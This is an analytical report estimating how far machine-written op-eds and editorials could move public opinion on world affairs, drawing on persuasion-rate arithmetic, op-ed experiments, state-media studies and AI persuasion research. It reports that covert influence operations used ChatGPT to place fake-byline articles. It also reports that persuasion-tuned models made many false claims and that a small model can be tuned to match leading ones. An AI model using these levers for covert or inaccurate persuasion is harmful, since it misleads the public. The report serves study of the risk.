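# How much automated editorial commentary could shift public opinion on world affairs

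## The question, the units and the formula

Automated commentary means opinion articles, editorials or expert analysis written wholly or mostly by a language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) and published in large quantities. Commentary on world affairs covers wars, alliances, sanctions, trade and foreign aid, which most people know about only from what others tell them.

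Worries about persuasion on such subjects are much older than the software. *Persuasion*, a survey of the field evidence by the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), cites Walter Lippmann, who argued in 1922 that democracy asks citizens for opinions on matters they cannot experience directly, and so leaves them at the mercy of persuaders. The survey also describes the opposite view, which dominated research for decades. Studies from the 1940s and 1950s followed voters through presidential campaigns and found that most ended more convinced of their original views and very few switched parties. Later work with better methods found real but mostly modest effects.

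Language models can write commentary for little money. How much that commentary shifts public opinion depends mostly on other quantities, such as how many people read it and how long any change in their opinions lasts. An estimate needs a value for each of these quantities.

### Who writes and who signs

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal ran an opinion essay by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller on the US Treasury's interventions in the bond market. A detection tool, Pangram, flagged it as machine-written, and Druckenmiller confirmed it, saying "I write everything using AI now" (Welch, 2026, *Billionaire Admits Wall Street Journal Op-Ed Was Written Using AI*). The Journal never told its readers that AI was used (Nover, 2026, *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*). Its editorial page editor said that what counts is whether the argument is the author's own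 and whether the author has the standing to make it. The Journal does not require opinion contributors to disclose AI use (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing*).

The best data on automated commentary cover real authors who use AI without saying so. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 44,803 opinion pieces from the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and the Washington Post through Pangram. The flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. Politicians, executives and scientists writing as guests accounted for much of it, while the share for veteran columnists stayed below 0.5%. Flagged pieces include those Pangram labelled "mixed", meaning that some passages looked human and others did not. Over the whole period, it labelled 0.85% of the pieces mixed and only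 0.11% AI-generated throughout. Counting every flagged piece as automated commentary could therefore overstate the amount in these papers by a factor of almost nine.

An outlet can also openly automate its own editorials. In 2025 the Italian daily Il Foglio launched a four-page AI edition with around 22 articles a day, three of them editorials, according to heise online's *Il Foglio AI*. The articles ranged from economics to foreign affairs, CJR reported, and each ran with no byline and a note saying that AI had written it. The edition was still running in August 2026, when Il Foglio (2026) observed that an AI without precise instructions tends towards "a collective editorial written over a university drinks party".

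Commentary can also appear under an invented author's name. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a covert influence operation, an attempt to sway opinion that hides who is behind it, and named it "Bogus Bylines". Operators in Iran used seven fake journalist identities to pitch articles on the US-Iran conflict and placed nearly 100 of them, counting republications, in about a dozen outlets (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They used ChatGPT to improve long articles and draft the pitches, so even this case is borderline under the definition.

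The most extreme form of automated commentary is a network of sites, in which one operator runs many outlets and uses a model to write all their content, making one argument seem to come from many independent sources. Russell and colleagues found a single-site version, a newspaper called Argonaut. Every article they checked was flagged as AI-generated, and they could find no trace of its reporters elsewhere.

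These differences affect the estimate because they change who reads the piece and what would have been published without the model. Druckenmiller had the Journal's readers and would very likely have published the same opinion anyway. A new network of sites starts with no readers and might not exist without the model.

### Three things that could shift

The first outcome is the public's average position on a foreign-policy question, such as whether to send weapons to an ally. A second is how important people think the issue is. Researchers call changes in this perceived importance "agenda-setting". A third is what governments do.

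These outcomes can change separately. A reader may finish an article on a distant war with the same view of it but a stronger sense that it matters. A ministry may change its policy because a few officials read an analysis that the public never saw, or may ignore a clear change in public opinion. People discussing "influence" can easily confuse these outcomes, usually by assuming that a small measured change in stated positions means a large change in policy. The estimating formula below applies only to the average position.

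### Converting the units

A seven-point agreement scale that runs from 1 to 7 spans six steps, so a shift of 0.5 is 0.5 ÷ 6 = 8.3% of the range, or 8.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Dividing by seven would wrongly give 7.1%.

A percentage point (pp) is either one point on such a 0–100 scale or one hundredth of a group of people, and a figure in pp means little unless the reader knows which. If support rises from 40% of people to 43%, it rises by 3 pp. The same change is a 7.5% increase in the number of supporters, which sounds larger.

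Many experiments report effects in standard deviations (SD) instead. The SD measures how widely opinions are spread, and dividing by it lets researchers compare results from different scales. Multiplying the effect by the SD of the original scale converts it back to points. If answers on a seven-point scale have an SD of 1.5, which is 25 points out of 100, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2.5 points. On a yes-or-no question with 40% in favour, the SD is √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.49, so an effect of 0.1 SD is 4.9 pp of people, almost twice the number for the seven-point scale.

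Converting a change in a scale average into a share of people changing sides causes the most trouble. An average can rise by 8.3 points because everyone moved half a step on the 1-to-7 scale, or because one person in twelve jumped from 1 to 7 and nobody else moved. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock 2019) argues for something close to the first case, in which people respond to persuasive information by moving in the same direction by about the same amount.

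If that is right, the number of people who change sides depends on how many started near the middle. For example, if everyone moves up 5 points on a 0–100 scale where 50 divides opponents from supporters, the people who started between 45 and 50 cross over. They make up 5% of the public if opinion is spread evenly along the scale, and 12.5% if half the public is spread evenly between 40 and 60. If half the public is at 20 and the other half at 80, nobody crosses. A 5-point move in opinion therefore does not always mean that 5% of people changed their minds, and a headline that reports it that way may be wrong.

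### The persuasion rate

For outcomes that are a plain yes or no, economists mostly use the persuasion rate: the share of people reached who changed to the favoured position, among those who did not already hold it. DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced it in 2007 in a study of Fox News, and *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) describes it as a central object of study across fields. The formula, as DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) give it in the journal version of *Persuasion*, amounts to this:

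**persuasion rate = (difference in support ÷ difference in exposure) ÷ share not already in favour**

Suppose 43% of people support a policy in a region where a newspaper circulates, compared with 40% in a similar region where it does not, and the share of people who read the paper is 50 percentage points higher in the first region. Dividing the difference in support by the difference in readership gives 0.03 ÷ 0.50 = 0.06. In the comparison region, 60% of people do not support the policy, so the persuasion rate is 0.06 ÷ 0.60 = 0.10, or 10%.

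Strictly, the last term is the share who would not be in favour if there were no message. Nobody observes that share, so DellaVigna and Gentzkow use the share not in favour in the comparison group instead. This is a good approximation if few people in that group saw the message or if the effect is small. In the example, suppose readership was 60% in one region and 10% in the other. The share in favour without any message would then be 39.4% rather than 40%, and the persuasion rate would be 9.9% rather than 10%.

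The two divisions can turn a small change into a large rate. In an example from the same survey, reminders to vote raise turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the target group received one and 80% would have voted anyway, the rate is 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. A study by Chiang and Knight of newspaper endorsements in the 2000 US presidential election, which the survey tabulates, illustrates the effect of the last term. Support for Al Gore was 75.5% with an unsurprising endorsement by the New York Times and 75.0% without it. That half-point difference gives a rate of 2.0%, because only a quarter of those readers were left to persuade. With a surprising endorsement in Denver, support was 55.1%, compared with 52.0% without it, which gives a rate of 6.5%.

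Fox News is the more instructive case for estimating effects on a whole public. The Republican vote share was 56.4% where the channel had arrived on local cable and 56.0% where it hadn't. The channel raised exposure by only 3.7 points, and the persuasion rate reported in the survey is 11.6%. The persuasion rate and the 0.4-point difference in vote share are both fair descriptions of the channel's effect, but only the difference in vote share measures how far the electorate moved.

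The measure also faces technical objections. In *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, Jun and Lee (2018) define the rate as the probability that someone who would not otherwise take the position takes it after the message. The formula matches that definition only if the message drives nobody away. A net gain of 3 people in 100 could mean that the message persuaded 3 people, or that it persuaded 5 and put off 2. Jun and Lee also show that the usual calculation can exceed 100%, which is impossible for a probability, and they warn in the abstract of the published version that it often overstates the true rate.

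The 10% figure also assumes that people who did not read the paper would have reacted like those who did. Without that assumption, Jun and Lee's bounds show that the rate for the whole public could be anywhere from 5% to 88% in the 43-against-40 example, if half of one region reads the paper and nobody in the other does. The rate also varies with the quality of the message and with what people believed beforehand, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow do not claim that it is constant.

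### The estimating formula

Run the persuasion rate backwards and it predicts a shift. Half the region read the paper, 60% of them were open to persuasion and 10% of those came over: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.03, the 3 points of the example. That is reach times the effect on an average reader. An estimate for automated commentary needs three corrections on top:

**shift = r × b × m × c × (1 − s)**

- **r**, reach: the share of the public that actually reads at least one piece.
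- **b**, the effect of one reading: the average change in a reader's opinion from one piece, measured against people who did not read it.
- **m**: what repetition and decay (the fading of a change after the reading) leave of that effect at the date of interest.
- **c**: the share of the effect that survives when people choose their own reading and meet counter-messages, meaning arguments, corrections or warnings that push the other way.
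- **s**, substitution: the share of the automated commentary that merely takes the place of human commentary that would have argued the same.

The answer is in the same unit as b, so the conversions have to be done first. Every other term except m is a share. According to *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), scholars and pundits commonly assume that the effect of a single exposure to partisan media fades quickly and that the effects of many exposures add up. Because m has to account for both fading and accumulation, it can exceed 1 when new readings add more than the old ones lose.

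People forget to account for substitution. *AI commentaries are an abomination* (Kennedy, 2026) points out that ghostwriters on staff or on contract already wrote many op-eds by officials and executives. If a model replaces the ghostwriter and the argument stays the same, the public reads what it would have read anyway. Substitution also happens in propaganda. OpenAI said that the Iranian operation and a Russian one it exposed alongside "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", according to Antoniuk. Some of that material would have existed without the model. The term (1 − s) is also a simplification, because it assumes that the displaced human article is equally persuasive.

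The formula does not include the number of articles published. A model that writes a million editorials instead of a hundred changes the result only if the extra editorials reach new readers, which raises r, or reach the same readers again, which may raise m.

Errors in the factors multiply, so three guesses that are each double the true value give an answer eight times too high. Multiplying averages is also accurate only if the factors are unrelated from person to person, and they probably aren't. The people who read most about foreign affairs may also have the firmest views on them, and c has to be set to account for this.

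### What a survey experiment measures

Most of the evidence on persuasive writing comes from forced-exposure experiments, in which participants do not choose what they read. Researchers give an article to a random part of the participants and give the others nothing or something unrelated, then ask everyone the same questions, often within minutes. The difference between the groups' average answers is b, and random assignment makes it a trustworthy estimate for that text, that question and those participants.

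The design fixes the other factors in advance. Everyone in the treated group gets the article, so reach is 100%. They read it once and are questioned immediately, so there is no repetition and no time for the effect to decay. They can't skip the article for something else, and no opponent replies. The comparison group usually reads no article on the subject, whereas outside the laboratory the alternative to a machine-written editorial is often a human-written one.

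Jun and Lee call a design sharp when everyone assigned to a message receives it and nobody else does, and they consider such designs rare in the social sciences. Even when researchers randomly gave people free Washington Post subscriptions, they could not easily observe who read the paper, and reading it may well have been correlated with people's politics.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have concentrated on the wrong quantity. High-exposure content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. If that is right, b, the factor researchers have measured best, explains the least about why some campaigns matter more than others.

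Researchers can measure part of m by adding a second survey some weeks later. They can also add a third group that reads a human-written article arguing the same side, to test whether automated and human-written articles are equally persuasive. Neither addition shows how many people would have opened the article if nobody had paid them to take part.

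## How far one opinion article moves a reader

The most direct measurement of b for human-written opinion articles comes from Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*. They gave each participant either nothing to read or one of five op-eds that had run in national publications, with its original masthead, headline and byline. All participants then answered the same questions about all five subjects.

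### Five op-eds and two groups of readers

All five op-eds took libertarian positions. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote four of them, and Senator Rand Paul wrote the other. The subjects were funding for Amtrak and other infrastructure, the treatment of climate sceptics, a flat income tax, vouchers in place of government-run health care for veterans, and the usefulness of Wall Street. None was about foreign affairs, so anyone who applies the results to commentary on wars or sanctions assumes that opinions on those subjects respond similarly.

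The general sample was 3,571 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, who received a dollar per survey. The elite sample was 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, law professors, financiers and other professionals, who were unpaid and whose version of the experiment omitted the climate op-ed. These counts come from the article's tables. Its text gives slightly lower ones, which *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* corrects along with eight other errors, none of which affects a conclusion.

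The effects below are in steps on a scale from 1 to 7, with the equivalent on a 0–100 scale in brackets.

| Op-ed | What the question asked about | General sample | Elite sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amtrak (Newsweek) | Spending on transport and infrastructure | 0.44 (7.3) | 0.44 (7.3) |
| Climate (Wall Street Journal) | How serious climate change is | 0.43 (7.1) | not tested |
| Flat tax (Wall Street Journal) | Support for a flat tax | 0.85 (14.2) | 0.41 (6.9) |
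| Veterans (New York Times) | Confidence in the veterans' department | 0.77 (12.8) | 0.05 (0.8) |
| Wall Street (USA Today) | Confidence in bankers and brokers | 0.92 (15.3) | 0.79 (13.2) |
| Average | | 0.68 (11.3) | 0.42 (7.0) |

The article's abstract gives a rounded figure of about half a scale point, between the two averages. Coppock and colleagues also built a broader index for each topic from four or five questions. The average effect on these indexes was 0.52 SD in the general sample and 0.28 SD in the elite sample.

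The effects varied widely around these averages. The veterans op-ed moved the general sample by almost 13 points and the elite sample by less than one. In the general sample, the Wall Street op-ed had twice the effect of the climate one. An estimate of the typical op-ed's effect based on only one article could easily be off by a factor of two.

The op-eds mostly changed opinions only on their own subjects. In the general sample, only two of the 20 effects measured on subjects an op-ed did not discuss were statistically significant. People who read the case for a flat tax did not adopt libertarian views in general. Similarly, an editorial against one round of sanctions would probably not change most readers' views of an alliance.

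Supporters of both parties moved toward the op-eds' positions. Averaged over the five op-eds, Republicans in the general sample, who were more likely to be sympathetic, moved 0.88 of a step (14.7 points), and Democrats moved 0.58 (9.7 points).

Coppock and colleagues questioned the general sample again after 10 and 30 days, and the elite sample after 10 days. The effects had fallen to about half their original size by day 10 but hardly fell further by day 30. The researchers suggest that an op-ed gives readers information, which stays with them, and also brings certain considerations to the front of their minds, which wears off. If half of the general sample's average effect survives, an op-ed that takes two to four minutes to read still moves opinion by between 5 and 6 points a month later.

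### The cost of changing a mind

Coppock and colleagues also estimated the cost of changing one mind with an op-ed. To measure a share of people rather than an average, they counted anyone above the comparison group's median index score as agreeing with the author. By this definition, half of the comparison group agreed. Among people who had read the op-ed, agreement was 20 percentage points higher in the general sample and 12 points higher in the elite sample.

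The 20 points and the 0.52 SD describe the same shift. If opinions follow a bell curve and everyone moves up by 0.52 SD, 20% of people cross the median, where opinions are most concentrated. With the dividing line at the 25th percentile instead of the median, the rise in the general sample is only 13 points. The researchers had not chosen a line in advance, and they report results for three. In another version of the abstract, Coppock and colleagues give the effect as 10 to 20 percentage points. A reader who mistook that for movement along a 0–100 scale would overstate b.

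The researchers' most optimistic estimate is 6 cents per mind changed, assuming an op-ed costs $5,000 to write and place, reaches 400,000 people and persuades 20% of them. The estimate rises to $2.50 if the op-ed costs $50,000 (roughly the price of an advertisement of that size in the New York Times), reaches 200,000 people and persuades 10% of them. They consider 50 cents to $3 reasonable. The audience figure is partly a guess, since it assumes that a quarter of the people who read a paper's opinion section read any given op-ed. The calculation also uses the effect measured immediately after reading. If half of that effect is gone ten days later, each lasting change costs twice as much, or $1 to $6. A language model would reduce the cost of writing the op-ed but not the price of space in the New York Times.

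An op-ed can cost little per mind changed and still have a tiny effect on national opinion. Coppock and colleagues estimate that even the most successful op-ed reaches about 0.2% of American adults. If 10% of those readers change their minds, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points.

### Television commentators and national polls

Page, Shapiro and Dempsey (1987), in *What Moves Public Opinion?*, collected 80 policy questions that American pollsters had asked twice in identical words, about three months apart on average. Of these, 32 concerned foreign or defence policy. The researchers then coded nearly 11,000 statements and actions from summaries of network television news from before and between the two polls. They recorded each one's source and which side it favoured, from +2 for clearly in favour of the policy to −2 for clearly against.

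Page and colleagues' regression estimates how opinion moved with each type of source while holding the others constant. One commentary scored +1, meaning probably in favour, was associated with a rise of 4.3 percentage points in the share of Americans supporting the policy. The figure was 3.4 points for a story about experts or research and 0.3 for a president's statement or action. The figures for foreign governments and individuals were close to zero. They concluded that Americans listen to foreigners only through American interpreters. If so, an article that a foreign government publishes under its own name should have a lower b than the same article by an American columnist.

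The 4.3 points describe the whole public, including people who never saw the commentary, so they are not a value for b. If a quarter of the public had seen it and nobody else had changed their view, support among those viewers would have had to rise by 17 points. The scoring also implies that a single clearly favourable commentary, scored +2, would go with a nationwide rise of almost 9 points, which is hard to believe as the effect of one broadcast.

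Page and colleagues did not believe it either. They suggested that commentary might reflect a consensus among journalists and politicians that reached the public through many channels at once, or a slant in the rest of the coverage. They also could not rule out that commentators were following their audiences. In their most striking example, public support for the SALT II arms treaty fell by 19 points between June and November 1979, while retired generals and arms experts were testifying against it. The experts may well have persuaded people, but their influence cannot be separated in the polls from the effect of other news that summer and autumn.

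The study is more useful as an upper limit. In these 80 cases, opinion changed by an average of about 5 percentage points between polls, from all causes combined. An estimate that one stream of automated commentary would shift national opinion by more than that within three months implies that the commentary has more influence than all the news of a typical three months in the 1970s and early 1980s.

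### Russian and Chinese state media

Experiments on foreign affairs mostly use video, so they provide only indirect evidence about articles. In *Questioning More*, Carter and Carter (2021) studied RT, the broadcaster that the Russian government founded in 2005 as Russia Today. Exposure to RT raised Americans' support for giving up their country's role as a cooperative global leader by 10 to 20 percentage points. The effect appeared among supporters of both parties and persisted when the researchers disclosed that the Russian government finances RT. This result is in some tension with the older finding that Americans do not listen to foreigners directly. RT had no effect on views of domestic politics or of the Russian government.

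Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues, in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience*, report a much larger effect. They recruited 6,276 people in 19 countries, about 330 in each, according to a summary by a Stanford research centre, SCCEI's *Can China Sell the “China Model” to a Global Audience?* Participants watched two Chinese government videos, two American ones, one of each, or two nature films. Of those who watched the nature films, 16% preferred China's political system to the American one. Of those who watched the Chinese videos, 54% did. The share preferring China's economic model rose from 30% to 58%, as The Diplomat (2024) reported. The American videos raised support for the American political system by only 8 percentage points. (SCCEI also puts China's political gain at 41%, which does not match the 38-point difference between its own two figures.)

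The response scale helps to explain such a large jump. Respondents used a six-point scale, according to Domino Theory's *Chinese Messaging More Effective Than America’s*, so they could not choose a neutral midpoint. The abstract of *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), the published version, describes the average respondent as moving from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. A move from 3 to 4 is one step out of five, or 20 points out of 100, but it changes which system the respondent prefers. If everyone had moved by exactly one step, the 38% who switched would be the people who started at 3.

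The contrast between the two governments also shrinks when measured as a persuasion rate. In every hundred people, 84 did not already prefer China's political system, and the Chinese videos persuaded 38 of them, a rate of 45%. Only 16 did not already prefer the American system, and the American videos persuaded 8 of them, a rate of 50%. On this measure the American videos were at least as persuasive, but there were few people left to persuade. Participants who watched one video from each side ended up 6 points more favourable to China's system than those who watched the nature films.

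Two members of the same team later got the opposite result for Chinese state media among Americans. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, built a copy of TikTok and had about 8,600 Americans use it for four minutes. Each minute of videos by pro-China influencers raised favourability towards China by 0.1 on a four-point scale, or 3.3 points out of 100, while each minute of Chinese state media lowered it by 0.05, or 1.7 points. The state media clips that lowered it most criticised the United States or showed off Chinese power. Neither type of video changed how many people signed a petition condemning the Chinese government.

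Some of those clips came from CGTN, the broadcaster whose videos had worked so well in the 19 countries. The clips were shorter and the audience was American, so the two results can both be right. But using b from the 19-country experiment to predict the effect of these clips would have got even the direction wrong.

### Is foreign-policy opinion easier to move?

A common argument is that opinions on foreign policy are easy to change because most people know little about the subject. Carter and Carter similarly argue that propaganda from abroad can shift beliefs about foreign affairs more easily than beliefs about conditions at home, which people can observe for themselves.

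Some of the evidence fits the idea that people change their views more when they know less about a subject. *Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco, 2023) reports that in the 19-country experiment, 43% of the people who watched only nature films believed that China had a democratic political system, and 48% believed that its citizens had a right to free speech. A video about Chinese government can greatly change the views of someone who starts with those beliefs. In the op-ed experiments, the elite sample, most of whom deal with policy for a living, moved about half as far as the general sample. The effect on the broader indexes was smallest for climate change, probably the most familiar of the five subjects.

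Whether people already have a settled opinion seems to matter more than whether the subject is domestic or foreign. RT did not change Americans' opinions of the Russian government, which is a foreign-affairs subject but one on which many Americans already had a settled opinion. Fewer had a firm view on how cooperative a global leader their country should be. RT also had no effect on domestic views, but this may be because the RT material did not discuss domestic subjects. The op-ed readers, too, hardly changed their views on subjects their article did not discuss.

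National opinion also changes less than the argument suggests. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) examined 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters repeated between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of them, opinion never changed by as much as 6 percentage points. Nearly half of the 556 significant changes were smaller than 10 points. Only 13% were 20 points or more, and those usually took many years.

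When opinion did change, Page and Shapiro could nearly always connect the change to an event such as a war or an economic downturn, to slow changes in society, or to new information in the media. For example, support for military action tends to rise when another country attacks American forces or allies. They also found that the public's reaction to one policy can often be predicted from its reaction to related ones. So a reader who has never heard of a particular treaty may still have views on treaties in general, or on the country that wants this one, and may also follow a politician they trust.

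Commentary may still influence how people respond to events. In the television study, events had little effect of their own once Page and colleagues accounted for the people who interpreted them. Commentary may therefore have its greatest influence just after a shock, before people have decided how to interpret it. Its influence is also easiest to overstate then, because someone who compares opinion before and after an invasion will attribute to editorials changes that the invasion caused. A randomised experiment avoids this error because the comparison group has lived through the same invasion.

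The argument therefore supports using a higher b for an obscure border dispute than for a war that has led the news for a year, but not a higher b for world affairs as a whole.

### Newspapers that changed sides

Survey experiments cannot show whether people respond the same way to the newspaper they normally read. A natural experiment can help, because something other than a researcher changes what people read. Several British newspapers switched their support to Labour before the 1997 general election. Coppock and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that a 2009 study by Ladd and Lenz compared readers of those papers with people who did not read them and found large effects.

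The switch matters because people tend to choose newspapers they already agree with, which makes most comparisons between readers and non-readers misleading. In this case, many readers had chosen their paper while it still supported the other side. The comparison is still weaker than a randomised one, because readers may have differed from non-readers in ways that made them more open to Labour that year. It also measures the effect of a newspaper over a whole campaign rather than of one article. That difference is even greater for the Sun's campaign against the European Union, which ran for decades.

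Persuasion rates let us compare surveys with real media. In the op-ed experiment, agreement rose by 20 percentage points in a group where 50% did not already agree, a persuasion rate of 0.20 ÷ 0.50, or 40%. That is three to twenty times the rates for Fox News and the newspaper endorsements of 2000. Some of the gap must arise because a vote for president is harder to change than an answer about Amtrak. Timing matters too, since people took the survey minutes after reading but vote days or weeks after.

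Field experiments, in which researchers send people newspapers in their daily lives, also find smaller effects. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford tested newspaper stories in both a laboratory and the field in 2013. Some attitudes changed a lot in the laboratory, but according to Coppock and colleagues, the field experiment found a significant effect on attitudes for only one of the 17 outcomes measured. They add that many people in such experiments may never have read what they received.

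An unread newspaper gives no evidence about b. In the formula, r already accounts for low readership and c for people's freedom to choose what they read, so also lowering b because field effects are small would count these factors twice.

### A range for b

For one human-written opinion article on world affairs, a defensible value of b is 3 to 10 points on a 0–100 scale, with 6 as a middle value. This is the effect immediately after reading, on someone who reads the whole article and sees no reply to it. The top of the range is just below the general sample's average of 11 points, and the middle is just below the elite sample's average of 7. The bottom allows for a weaker article, readers with firm views on the subject, or measurements that overstate the effect. The range is for average effects, so individual articles can fall outside it. The Wall Street op-ed moved the general sample by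 15 points, and the Chinese state clips moved Americans in the opposite direction from the one intended.

If opinions are not sharply polarised, a 6-point shift moves roughly 6% to 15% of readers from opposing a policy to supporting it, depending on how many start near the middle.

The range is lower than the headline results because several errors push those results up. One is that the participants were not typical readers. Those recruited through Mechanical Turk were paid for their attention, unlike someone glancing at an editorial over breakfast. Coppock and colleagues point out that Mechanical Turk results usually match those from nationally representative samples, which eases concern about the kind of people who take part, but not about the effect of paying them. For the elite sample, the researchers emailed 32,498 people, and fewer than 7% completed the survey. Professionals who agree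 to answer a stranger's questionnaire may also be more willing than their colleagues to consider a stranger's argument.

The size of the measured effect also depends on the survey questions. Coppock and colleagues chose questions as close as possible to each op-ed's argument, which is sensible for detecting an effect. A national poll is more likely to include a broad question, such as whether a country should do more or less abroad, and a single article about an arms shipment will change answers to that question less.

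Surveys taken right after reading include the part of the effect that fades within days. They may also pick up participants' guesses about what the researchers hoped to hear, although effects that last a month are hard to explain that way. The factor for repetition and decay, m, accounts for the fall by about half. If the estimate starts from the effect after ten days instead, b is 1.5 to 5 points and m excludes the first ten days' decay.

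Published results also tend to be the strongest ones. Suppose the true effect of an article is 3 points and many teams measure it, each with a standard error of 2 points. Only estimates above 3.9 points will be statistically significant, and those estimates average 5.2. If journals print only the significant estimates, the average published effect will be more than 70% too large. The op-ed study is less exposed to this bias because its authors registered most of their analysis in advance and Cato, which paid the participants, had agreed to publication whatever the results. The bias remains for anyone who takes values of b from the studies that get the most attention. For example, The Diplomat and two research centres reported the Chinese experiment's jump from 16% to 54%, which is several times larger than the effect a single editorial is likely to have.

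## Whether a machine-written article persuades more or less

The range of 3 to 10 points for b comes from articles that people wrote. Estimating the effect of automated commentary also requires knowing whether b changes when a language model writes the text and everything else stays the same.

### GPT-3 against real propaganda

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), an early test, used six short articles on foreign affairs that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably backed by Iran or Russia. The subjects included American drone strikes, sanctions, the war in Syria and Saudi money for the US-Mexico border wall. For each subject, the team gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, one or two sentences containing the original article's main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote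 three articles per subject, 18 in all.

The researchers then reduced each original to a single claim, such as "Western sanctions have led to a shortage of medical supplies in Syria". In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person rated four of the claims without reading anything about them, and the other two after reading an article on each.

| What people had read | Share agreeing with the claim | Persuasion rate |
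|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% | – |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% | 30% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% | 25% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% | 28% |
| GPT-3, with better-written prompts | 46.4% | 29% |
| GPT-3, with better-written prompts and only the best article on each subject | 52.7% | 37% |

The last column applies the persuasion-rate formula to the agreement figures.

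Unedited GPT-3 articles had 83% of the effect of the originals (19.1 points versus 23.0), and a few bad articles caused most of the shortfall. After the researchers removed the two that never made the claim, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Better prompts had a similar result, perhaps because they kept GPT-3 from imitating typos and grammatical errors in the originals.

The 52.7% figure makes GPT-3 look more persuasive than the human propagandists, but Goldstein and colleagues used the same survey answers to pick the best article on each subject. Some of those articles will have ranked first by luck. If three articles are equally persuasive and each measurement has a standard error of 2.5 points, the highest measurement will be about 2 points too high on average. An operator choosing articles without a survey might gain much less than the table suggests.

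None of these agreement rates should be used as b in the formula, because the claims are statements of fact that few Americans had any reason to hold a view on. Someone who has just read that Saudi Arabia promised money for the border wall, and knows nothing else about it, may well agree that it did without changing their position on a policy. Only the ratio of the agreement rate for machine text to that for human text carries over, and for GPT-3 it was between about 0.8 and 1.

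A real propaganda outlet later provided a similar comparison. DC Weekly, a site with Russian ties that posed as an American news outlet, copied its articles from other publications until September 2023, when its operators began using GPT-3 to rewrite them. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) tested ten randomly chosen articles about the war in Ukraine from each period on 880 Americans. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' claims. The copied articles did so slightly more, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The site's daily output rose 2.4 times, which could affect how many people it reached or how often, but not b.

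### What a short message by a newer model does

GPT-3 is now very old. The best evidence on later models comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, including foreign policy and defence. Most participants argued with a chatbot, but in two of the experiments some only read a 200-word persuasive message, written by GPT-4o in one and GPT-4.5 in the other.

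The researchers found that conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points, or 41%, more than its message did, so the message must have moved them 7.2 points (2.94 ÷ 0.41). For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%, so the message must have moved readers 6.9 points (3.60 ÷ 0.52). Adding the 3.60 back gives 10.5 points for a conversation with GPT-4.5, which matches the figure the researchers give elsewhere in the paper.

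A 7-point shift after a minute's reading is slightly above the middle value of 6 for a human-written article and well within the range. It is smaller than the 11-point shift from the libertarian op-eds in their general sample, though those were longer. The experiments had no human-written message for comparison, so we can't tell from them whether the machine wrote better or worse than a person would have. They also had features that raise most survey results, such as paid participants and questions asked immediately after reading.

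### What made the models more persuasive

The rest of the 2025 experiments concern conversation, but they show what kind of improvement to expect from better models. Model size mattered less than many people feared. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training computing power was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion. Among models that large companies had developed and tuned themselves, size had no reliable effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but had different later training differed by 3.5 points.

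Targeted training could also make a weak model competitive. Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, generate at least 12 possible replies, and built a second model to pick the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. An operator can therefore get the persuasiveness of a leading company's model without using that model or needing the company's permission.

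Personalisation had very little effect. Giving the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, politics and other details, added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Published commentary is the same for every reader, so it misses out on only this small gain.

Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. The effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. The instruction did not help every model, though. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave it to four other chatbots and found that it reduced GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people persuaded from 17 percentage points to 13.

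Many of the extra facts were wrong. In the 2025 experiments, 78% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate under other instructions, but only 62% were when it was told to argue with information. With GPT-4.5, the figure fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When told to make things up, a large Llama model made more false claims but persuaded no better. A machine-written commentary full of figures may therefore persuade well but also contain many errors for opponents to correct.

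A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. That result is for conversations, so the op-ed experiments are still the better guide for articles. In those experiments, about half the effect remained after a month.

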